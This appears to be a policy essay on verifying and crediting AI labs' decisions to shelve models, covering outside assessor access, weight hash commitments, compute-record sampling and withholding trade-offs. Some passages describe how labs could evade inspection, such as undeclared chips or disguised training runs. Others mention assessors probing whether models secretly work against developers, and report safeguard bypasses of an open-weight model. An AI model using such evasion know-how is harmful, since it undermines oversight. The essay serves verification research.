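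Even a sealed entry can reveal something through its timing. If a code appears in the log three days after Harbour finishes a large test, rivals will guess that the test found something. Companies could avoid this by filing one sealed entry every month, whether or not they had made a decision. Most entries would contain only a signed statement that there was nothing to report. A company that wanted to hide a decision would then have to sign a false statement, whereas today it can stay silent.

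## How outsiders can check the claim

Outsiders can check Harbour's record of shelving its coding model, H-3, by testing the model, inspecting files and questioning staff. If a company says it never built a model, there is no model to test, so outsiders have to look for signs that it did build one, mainly in records of how the company used its chips.

### Checking a model that exists

An outside assessor needs to confirm that H-3 can do what Harbour reported, that the version being tested is the one Harbour shelved, that nobody uses it more widely than Harbour says, and that managers discussed safety when they decided to shelve it.

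An assessor can check capability by repeating the test. Harbour reported that novices using H-3 broke into a test network in 9 of 20 attempts. If an assessor recruits other novices and sees only six break-ins in 20 attempts, Harbour may still have reported honestly. If the true success rate is 45 per cent, six or fewer successes will occur about 13 per cent of the time. Three or fewer would be much more suspicious, because that happens about once in 200 repeats.

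A company that wants credit for restraint has a reason to make its model look more dangerous than it is, whereas assessors usually worry that a company will make its model look safer. Harbour could hand over H-3 without its safeguards and present the result as the danger it had spared the public, even if the version it planned to sell would have refused most of the assessor's requests. The assessor should test the version that customers would have received.

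Variants of an AI model can respond very differently to the same safety test, even when they share the same underlying weights. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, covers several such variants of one OpenAI model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one test, an agent tried to get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request, and one with no biological safeguards refused none. An early variant without OpenAI's separate biology filters refused only 2.1 per cent of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

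An assessor therefore needs more than a name to identify a model. If Harbour published a hash commitment for H-3's weights on the day it shelved the model, an assessor can later confirm that the file has not changed. The commitment should also cover the filters, instructions and other software around the model. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

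To find out how widely people use the model, the assessor needs access logs, which record who loaded it, when, and how much computing it used. According to Harbour's record, twelve engineers may use H-3 on machines without internet access. If the logs show 4,000 hours of chip time but billing records for the same machines show 9,000, somebody ran 5,000 hours of work that is missing from the logs.

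Clean logs for H-3 would not rule out a copy under another name. Harbour could train a new model on H-3's answers and sell that instead. To check for this, an assessor can put the same few hundred unusual questions to H-3 and to Harbour's public products. If the answers contain the same odd mistakes, the assessor has reason to look at how Harbour trained the products.

To check whether managers discussed safety, the assessor needs documents and interviews. The most useful documents are those staff wrote before anyone planned an announcement, such as the testers' report and the minutes of the meeting on 14 May. The assessor should interview people separately and include some who were worse off because of the decision, such as the head of sales. These sources can establish that managers talked about the danger, but they are weaker evidence that managers made the decision because of it, since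 Harbour may also have had a commercial reason.

### What Anthropic has allowed

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team of six METR employees "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them.

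METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, as EconoTimes notes, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

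These are good terms for checking a decision to hold back. They would let METR read internal documents, talk to the people involved and report that Anthropic's account was wrong. METR might still not see everything relevant, because Anthropic could decline to give it access to a particular subject.

From August to October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training computation, staffing and AI use. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

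Redactions also made the results hard to check. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know what kinds of evidence they have to take on trust.

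METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic as well as to support it. It read a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report and compared the conclusions with other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2025) found the redactions in a different Anthropic report justified on balance. A similar review could help when a shelved model's test results are too dangerous to publish, because an outsider would have read both the public and the unredacted versions of the report.

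METR's independence is open to question. It takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the METR team working there, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

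Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The last point is the most serious, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. It matters more for a promise to keep a model shelved for years than for a single decision, for which METR needs only a few weeks of access.

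### What OpenAI has allowed

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work with the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Further terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

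| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI cannot demand a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably its monitoring | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
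| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | A report on released models only |

None of the four is tasked with finding out why OpenAI cancelled a launch. Apollo Research will see selected unreleased models and records from their training, so it might come across relevant evidence while doing other work.

Interviews at OpenAI are also more restricted than at Anthropic. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. If an employee said that GPT-6.1 Astra was really too expensive to launch, Apollo could investigate the claim but could not publish it on the employee's word alone.

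Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said of employees, "They tell you what you’re missing." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

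Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access does not amount to that. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge.

### Why shelved models are a blind spot

The publication terms are strictest for models that developers hold back. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under its agreement it may not publish results about such models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could use those findings to question a decision, but the public would not see them.

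An older OpenAI contract has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with outside testers, who need written approval before they publish. The extracts define a non-public model as one OpenAI has not released to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. Anything a tester learns by using such a model is confidential.

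SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI early findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published a summary on 2 December. Under the 2025 terms, SecureBio would have needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. If OpenAI had shelved the model on 14 November, the results would have stayed confidential without that approval, even if they strongly supported the decision. OpenAI may have agreed different terms with SecureBio since then.

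An assessor could still confirm a decision to hold back without giving competitors or attackers much help. For H-3, the assessor could state in three sentences that it tested the shelved version, found break-ins at about the rate Harbour reported, and saw no sign of use outside the approved group. Developers could give assessors a standing right to publish a statement of that length.

Assessors also need to see models earlier than they usually do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses risks from its earlier use inside the company. The argument is even stronger for a cancelled model, which may never reach the stage when developers normally bring in testers.

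Competing companies have already shown that earlier access is possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Anyone repeating the exercise could also ask each company which models it had shelved since the previous round.

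### Tests that keep secrets on both sides

The two sides can show each other less by using a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot read. Harbour could load H-3's weights into one, and the assessor could load a set of test questions. The enclave would run the test and release only the score and a digital signature identifying the weights and questions used. This would keep the weights secret and prevent Harbour from preparing H-3 for the questions.

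An enclave would require both sides to trust the maker of the chip. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. But producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computing than running the model, so an enclave is more practical for now.

These methods suit narrow questions that can be scored automatically. They would not help with H-3's most important test, in which novices spent hours working with the model. An assessor who receives only a score will also miss any danger that nobody thought to test for.

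### Boards, audits and whistleblowers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors, which limits how far the public can rely on the results. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022), Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University had earlier proposed a neutral board to review outside researchers' applications for access to models. Developers would tell the board which models they were willing to open to study. The board would make recommendations on the applications, but the developer would make the final decision.

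With a wider role, such a board could oversee a staged release and judge at each step whether the evidence justified adding users or releasing a stronger version. A board that worked with many developers would depend less on the goodwill of any one of them. But like a regulator that examines only planned releases, it would not see a model that a developer had already dropped.

Illinois has gone further than other states in requiring outside checks. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. An auditor checking whether a company followed its safety framework would have reason to look at a model that the framework required it to hold back. The audit might not cover a model that the company held back by choice, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because no rule required that decision.

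Audits also happen only once a year, so a company would have time to tidy its files, whereas an employee can report a problem immediately. California's SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law.

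A safety tester who knew that Harbour had invented its reason for shelving H-3 could report it as a false statement under SB 53 and be protected. Harbour's head of sales might know more about the real reason, but would have to rely on other employment laws for protection. SB 53 gives neither of them a right to tell a newspaper. If nobody comes forward, that is only weak evidence that a company told the truth, because staff may be afraid or may never have heard about the decision.

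### Looking for a model that nobody built

A promise not to build something has to be precise before anyone can check it. An inspector could disprove the statement "We did no training run above 10²⁶ operations between January and June", whereas "We did not build a dangerous model" depends on what counts as dangerous. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most of what companies now claim about safety is too vague to verify. She would rather have outside researchers investigate the risks and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

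For claims about training, the most direct evidence is computing use, because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit set out how an inspector could check it:

1. The company keeps a record of each training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights from different points in the run.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights it is working on, in a form that an inspector can later read.
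3. The inspector picks chips at random and asks the company to match each snapshot to a run it has declared. By repeating short stretches of the training, the inspector can check that the declared run really produces those weights.
4. Governments keep track of who buys advanced chips, so that nobody can assemble a large hidden supply.

The company would not have to publish its models or data, but the third step relies on software that somebody would first have to build and install on the chips.

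Later work has added other sources of evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate approaches, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one approach fails, another may still catch a violation. They also warn that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

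In September 2026 Dario Amodei presented employee-like access for outside evaluators as the main way to verify any promise by AI companies to slow down. METR's planned check of Anthropic's computing would have been a small trial of this idea, which makes its cancellation more disappointing. METR would have examined the total computing used for safety work and for capability work. Searching for a hidden run is a different task, but both begin with a reliable account of what the chips were doing.

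### How many records to inspect

An inspector can check a random sample of records instead of every one. If a share f of the records belongs to a forbidden run, one randomly chosen record misses the run with probability 1 − f, and n independently chosen records all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one record from the run is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A company that has 100,000 chips and keeps one record per chip per hour would produce 876 million records a year. A secret run that used 10,000 of the chips for a tenth of the year would account for 1 per cent of them. If an inspector checked 300 records at random, the chance of finding at least one from the secret run would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The total number of records hardly affects this chance, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

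Smaller runs are harder to find. If the run accounts for only 0.1 per cent of the records, the inspector has a 26 per cent chance of finding it with a sample of 300, and needs to sample almost 3,000 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses at random across both chips and hours. An inspector who picked one chip and read 300 hours of its records would probably find nothing, since nine chips in ten never took part in the run. The company must also lock its records before it learns which ones the inspector will choose. Otherwise it could rewrite only those.

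The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every forbidden record they check. If a disguise works half the time, the share of records the inspector can recognise as forbidden falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and the chance of catching the run by checking 300 records falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

### What defeats the inspection

Sampling is useless if the forbidden run used chips that the company never declared. In that case f is zero, and the inspector could read every record without finding the run. The company might have bought the chips through another firm or rented them abroad. Sales records, electricity use and satellite images of data centres can help inspectors find a large hidden site. A small site, or a few thousand chips in a rented building, would be much harder to find.

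People might reveal what the records leave out. If 30 employees know about a hidden run and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will report it is 79 per cent, by the same formula. But the employees' choices are not independent, because they share the same managers and a threat to sue the first person who talks could silence them all.

A company can also disguise forbidden training as ordinary work. Reinforcement learning makes this easier because the model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Shavit's method, in which an inspector repeats part of the training, should expose many false descriptions of the work. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspector has to accept small mismatches. A careful cheater would try to keep changes to the training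 within that margin.

The fastest-growing problem is efficiency. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in model capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of them were among the most capable models in the world at the time. A promise to stay below 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model, would not have ruled out any of those models.

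The earlier *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the secret run that took up 1 per cent of the company's records would take up only 0.17 per cent a year later and 0.03 per cent after two years. The chance of finding it by checking 300 records would drop from 95 per cent to 39 per cent after one year and 8 per cent after two. An inspector could examine more records, but a smaller run is also easier to move to undeclared chips.

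Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and limiting it may slow a company down even if it does not cap what the company can build. But to check a promise about capability, inspectors would need to test the company's internal models as well as count its chips. They would have to trust the company to hand over its best model, or search for one it has hidden.

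Even a perfect inspection could show only that a training run did not happen, but not why. Attic, the ten-person company that could never afford the chips, would pass every year. To show that it held back for safety, a company would need the same kind of evidence as for a shelved model, such as a budget, a reserved block of chips and a dated decision not to use them.

| Claim | Evidence | Position in December 2026 |
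|---|---|---|
| The withheld model has the stated capability | Outside tests of the version planned for release | Possible today if the developer agrees, though it may block publication |
| Managers discussed safety when they decided | Dated documents and free interviews | Possible today under METR's terms at Anthropic; needs wider access at OpenAI |
| The tested model is the one the company shelved | A hash commitment for the weights and surrounding software | Needs new access |
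| Nobody is using the model more widely | Access logs compared with computing bills, including for models trained on its answers | Needs new access |
| No large training run took place on declared chips | Random samples of computing records | Needs new access and technology that is not yet in place |
| No training run took place on undeclared chips | Chip sales, electricity use and whistleblowers | Mostly rests on trust |
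| No smaller run produced the same capability | Tests of every internal model | Mostly rests on trust |
| The company would have gone ahead without the safety concern | Earlier plans and budgets, which can support the claim but not prove it | Rests partly on trust |
| Staff dropped an idea for safety before any work began | The memories of those involved | Rests on trust |

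## How much credit a decision deserves

After checking a decision to hold back as far as possible, an outsider still has to judge how much good it did. A rough estimate needs four numbers:

credit = p × (h − b) × m

Here p is the probability that the developer would otherwise have released the system, h is the harm avoided each month, b is the benefit lost each month, and m is the number of months until a substitute appears.

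Suppose a lab withholds a model that it had a 60 per cent chance of launching. Each month on the market, the model would have done 10 units of harm and 2 units of good, where a unit might be $1 million. A month of delay is therefore worth 8 units if the lab would otherwise have launched the model, or 4.8 after allowing for the chance that it wouldn't have. The lab earns 14.4 units of credit if a rival offers the same capability after three months, and 57.6 if the rival takes 12 months.

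Quarry, the invented lab whose finance department had already ruled out a launch, would score zero because its p was zero. The score can also be negative. A three-month delay to a model that would have done 2 units of harm and 10 of good scores −14.4, and a longer delay lowers the score further.

Multiplying averages like this assumes that the lab was as likely to launch a very dangerous model as a mild one. Suppose the model is equally likely to do 4 or 16 units of harm a month. Suppose also that there was a 90 per cent chance the lab would have launched the milder model, but only a 30 per cent chance it would have launched the more harmful one, because its lawyers would probably have blocked it. The averages are still 10 units and 60 per cent, but three months of delay are now worth only 9 units.

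### How long until a substitute appears

Since p cannot exceed 1, certainty that the launch was coming would raise the first estimate only from 14.4 to 24 units. The number of months, m, varies far more. It was close to zero when Meta withheld Voicebox, because companies were already selling voice cloning, but years passed before Clearview AI sold the kind of face recognition that Google had declined to offer. Estimates of monthly harm can vary even more, but they are mostly guesses, whereas several groups have measured how quickly open-weight models catch up.

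For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first scored as well to when the open-weight model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. By 3 December, the figure for Kimi had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. The 64-day figure is better for judging a delay, because the wait for a substitute ends when the substitute is released.

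Open-weight models seem to take longer to catch up with closed models in hacking than they do on average across all abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In May, Epoch AI had put the average lag across all abilities at four months.

If everything else in the example stays the same, a wait of 64 days gives the lab about 10 units of credit and a wait of six and a half months gives it about 31, even though the lab's own conduct is identical in both cases.

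The measured gap depends on the test too. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train their models towards public tests, so the longer figure may be closer to the real difference in ability. The gap also changes over time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag in hacking at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

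These averages can be checked against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. On 29 September, the company's own researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Anthropic benefits from this finding because it makes the company's own restriction and safeguards look worthwhile. But a US government testing centre had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so the wait for a substitute was probably less than six months.

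These lags may understate the effect of withholding a model more capable than any on sale. Raschka starts counting when a closed model is released, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Rivals can also copy a released model through distillation, which they can't do with a secret one. Withholding such a model may therefore delay public access to its abilities by much more than 64 days.

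### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a delay no value after a substitute arrives, but defences built during the delay keep reducing harm. If three months of repairs reduce the harm from the substitute by 1 unit a month for two years, they add 0.6 × 24 = 14.4 units, which doubles the original estimate.

Publishing a fix can also create a short-lived danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A head start for defenders is worth less if users are slow to install the fixes.

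The formula also treats a substitute as equally usable by everyone. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Anyone may download its weights, but a lone criminal or a small hospital would struggle to run them. The formula also leaves out accidents inside the company, which may continue after it cancels a launch, and any effect the decision has on what rivals do.

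### Who loses access

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* replaces the single wait for a substitute with two, one for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and one for scattered defenders. A third group, opportunistic attackers, uses whatever is easy to get.

In Commey's model, a lab with a finished system can control access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights with safeguards at once, or publish them with almost none. For each option, Commey adds up the benefits over time and subtracts the harm, giving less weight to later years, then deducts a one-off penalty for anything irreversible. The harm rises faster and faster as attackers get further ahead of defenders.

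Commey's main simplifying assumptions are that sophisticated attackers and defenders find substitutes independently and at constant rates, and that a substitute either does the whole job or does nothing. Commey also assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards from published weights, and that the lab sticks to its announced plan.

Withholding a model deprives defenders and opportunistic attackers the most, and which group matters more depends on what each would do with the model. In one of Commey's examples, sophisticated attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to the attackers. After one year, immediate release has still added more to the attackers' expected capability (0.68 units) than to the defenders' (0.61 units).

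The response to the Hugging Face hack shows how limits on AI models can hinder defenders. The company's investigators needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused to process the attack code, so the team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines. The models' safeguards caused the problem, but withholding a model can affect defenders in a similar way.

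Commey also calculates the chance that selected defenders put protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. At Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95 a year, a three-month head start succeeds 42 per cent of the time, a one-year head start 70 per cent, and an unlimited one only 72 per cent. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4, a one-year head start succeeds 11 per cent of the time. Helping defenders work faster can therefore achieve more than extending the delay. This is a reason to worry that so few of the flaws reported through Project Glasswing had been patched by November.

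In the baseline case, the best option is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediately publishing the weights with safeguards. Controlled access comes third. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and release with few safeguards in 6.8 per cent. Controlled access did much better when opportunistic misuse was common. It was best in 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for such misuse and 38.2 per cent in the highest. Its share changed less, falling from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent, as sophisticated attackers found substitutes faster.

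These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey widened the input ranges, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3 per cent. Nobody has measured the most important inputs, such as how long each group takes to find a substitute.

The credit formula can use a separate wait for each group. Suppose opportunistic attackers would have caused 6 of the 10 units of monthly harm and wait 12 months for a substitute. Sophisticated attackers would have caused the other 4 and wait three months, and legitimate users lose 2 units a month for five months. The credit is then 0.6 × (72 + 12 − 10), or 44.4 units. Applying the three-month wait to all three groups would have given 14.4.

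### Ways of giving credit

Without some outside reward, a lab's own interests are a poor guide to how much it should hold back. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on the lab, so a lab may restrict a model more than is good for society. It may also release models too freely when the harm from misuse falls on other people. Outsiders could reward restraint through safety indexes, purchasing rules, insurance or recognition for staff, though there is little evidence yet on how well any of these would work for AI.

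Safety indexes are the easiest place to start, because they already exist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded seven companies in July 2025, and Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. An index could give companies points for keeping a dated record of every serious warning and letting an outside assessor inspect the record. Giving points for each shelved model would be a mistake, because a careful company may have few dangerous models to shelve. The share of serious warnings that led to action is a better measure, although a company could raise its share by classifying fewer warnings as serious.

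Purchasing rules add a financial incentive based on the same information. A health ministry choosing an AI supplier could require bidders to keep such a record and reject any bidder that had misled an assessor. The contract would then reward a company that had shelved a model, even though the ministry would never buy that model. Large buyers have the most influence, but they also have a reason to want the most capable product, so a rule with many exceptions would achieve little.

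Insurance rewards caution without anyone having to prove a motive. If releasing a model carries a 2 per cent chance of a $500 million claim, an insurer needs to charge at least $10 million to cover it, and a lab that shelves the model saves the premium. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company combined insurance with inspections, which gave factory owners a financial reason to maintain their boilers. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, but AI catastrophes have no such history. The largest could also exceed any insurer's funds, and a lab has little reason to insure against harm for which it isn't legally liable.

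People who raise a concern can be recognised even when their company stays silent. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. The Future of Life Institute honoured him with an award in 2018, after his death. A company can recognise its staff sooner by counting good safety judgement towards promotion. It should reward accurate forecasts written down before the decision, rather than cancelled releases, because otherwise a tester could earn a promotion by exaggerating dangers.

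Companies face the same temptation on a larger scale. If training a dangerous model costs $20 million and shelving it earns a reputation worth $30 million, a company can gain $10 million from a model it never meant to sell. Such a model should score zero under the credit formula, because p is zero. But the company could draw up a launch plan to make p look high, and it could claim more credit by making the model more dangerous.

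Factories have responded to a similar incentive. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some Russian plants earned carbon credits for destroying waste gases that strongly warm the climate. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that the plants produced more of these gases than ever before once they could earn more credits by doing so.

A reward that does not grow with the danger would weaken this incentive. Assessors could also subtract the risk the lab created by building the model, including the risk of theft. That would favour labs that stop before training, when there is no model to steal, but these labs also have the least evidence that they would otherwise have gone ahead.

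### A warning from forest carbon

Carbon markets have already tried paying people for something that did not happen. Projects that protect tropical forests sell credits for trees that people would otherwise have cut down. To calculate the number of credits, a project compares the remaining forest with a baseline, a forecast of deforestation without the project. The seller has a reason to exaggerate this baseline, which serves the same purpose as p in the credit formula.

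West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, examined 27 such projects in six countries. They compared each site with a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of unprotected areas that had lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. If the protected site later lost less forest than its synthetic control, the project had probably reduced deforestation.

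Only 6 of the 26 sites in the final comparison showed some evidence of an additional reduction in deforestation. Eighteen projects published enough information for West and colleagues to check their credits. These projects had forecast that they could generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide. Using the synthetic controls, West and colleagues estimated that only 5.5 million of these, or 6.2 per cent, represented additional reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions, almost three times the 5.5 million.

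West and colleagues suggest three reasons for the inflated baselines. Some sellers may have honestly expected deforestation to continue at its past rate. Baselines usually stayed fixed for ten years, even if conditions changed. Other sellers may have exaggerated the baselines on purpose. All three could happen in AI, where a lab might base its forecast on an old launch plan, fail to update it when demand fell, or invent the plan to earn credit.

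Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) argue in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that the study's satellite data missed much of the deforestation and that some comparisons were poor. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three of the four comparison areas were mainly savanna. Removing one step in the selection of comparison areas reversed the result for seven sites. These criticisms can be right even though Mitchard and several co-authors work for Space Intelligence, a company that maps forests, and another co-author advises Verra, whose standard certifies the projects.

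Even so, correcting what they considered calculation errors raised the share of genuine credits only from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent. They think better data would raise it much further, but they gave no estimate of their own. Another study, which West and colleagues cite, found that protected sites lost about 0.2 per cent of their forest a year, while similar unprotected land lost 0.4 per cent. The projects may well have saved forest, but probably much less than they sold credits for.

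There is no reason to expect the same percentages in AI. But credit is easier to judge for forests, because researchers can compare protected land with similar unprotected land, though they still argue about whether it is similar enough. A shelved frontier model usually has no such comparison. West and colleagues recommend that governments set baselines, or that projects compare themselves with control areas as events unfold. In AI, an outside assessor could similarly estimate the chance of a launch before the safety tests, when the lab does not yet know whether it will want credit for cancelling.

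### When rivals hold back too

A decision could be worth more if rivals also held back, because the substitute would arrive later. In the first example, an agreement that extended the wait from 3 to 12 months would raise the benefit from 14.4 to 57.6 units. But each company may do better by breaking the agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, which the following payoffs illustrate.

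| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 3 each | Lab 0, rival 4 |
| Lab releases | Lab 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

If the rival holds back, the lab gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If the rival releases, the lab gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. The lab gets more by releasing in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both release and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

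Detection can change this. Suppose that if one lab breaks the agreement, there is a probability q that the other finds out and releases too. The first lab's expected payoff from breaking the agreement is then 4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q, or 4 − 3q. Holding back gives it 3, so it has no reason to break the agreement if q is at least one third.

That threshold is low, but it assumes that the rival responds at once. If the first lab gets half the benefit of a lone release before the rival catches up, its payoff when caught is 2.5, and q must be at least two thirds. A larger payoff from a lone release also makes the agreement harder to keep. If it were worth 10, perhaps because the model could speed up the lab's own research, q would have to be at least 78 per cent even if the rival responded at once.

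A breach also has to be detected and matched. If inspectors using chip records and whistleblowers catch 60 per cent of breaches, but the rival matches only half of those, q is 30 per cent and a lab still gains by breaking the agreement. Even with perfect detection, a lab that expects its rival to release anyway will release too, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0.

### Two appeals for pacing

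On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

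The signatories' reasoning closely matches the game. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Experts told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to everyone at once, with a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Verification would raise q, and common rules would reduce the fear of being the only one to stop.

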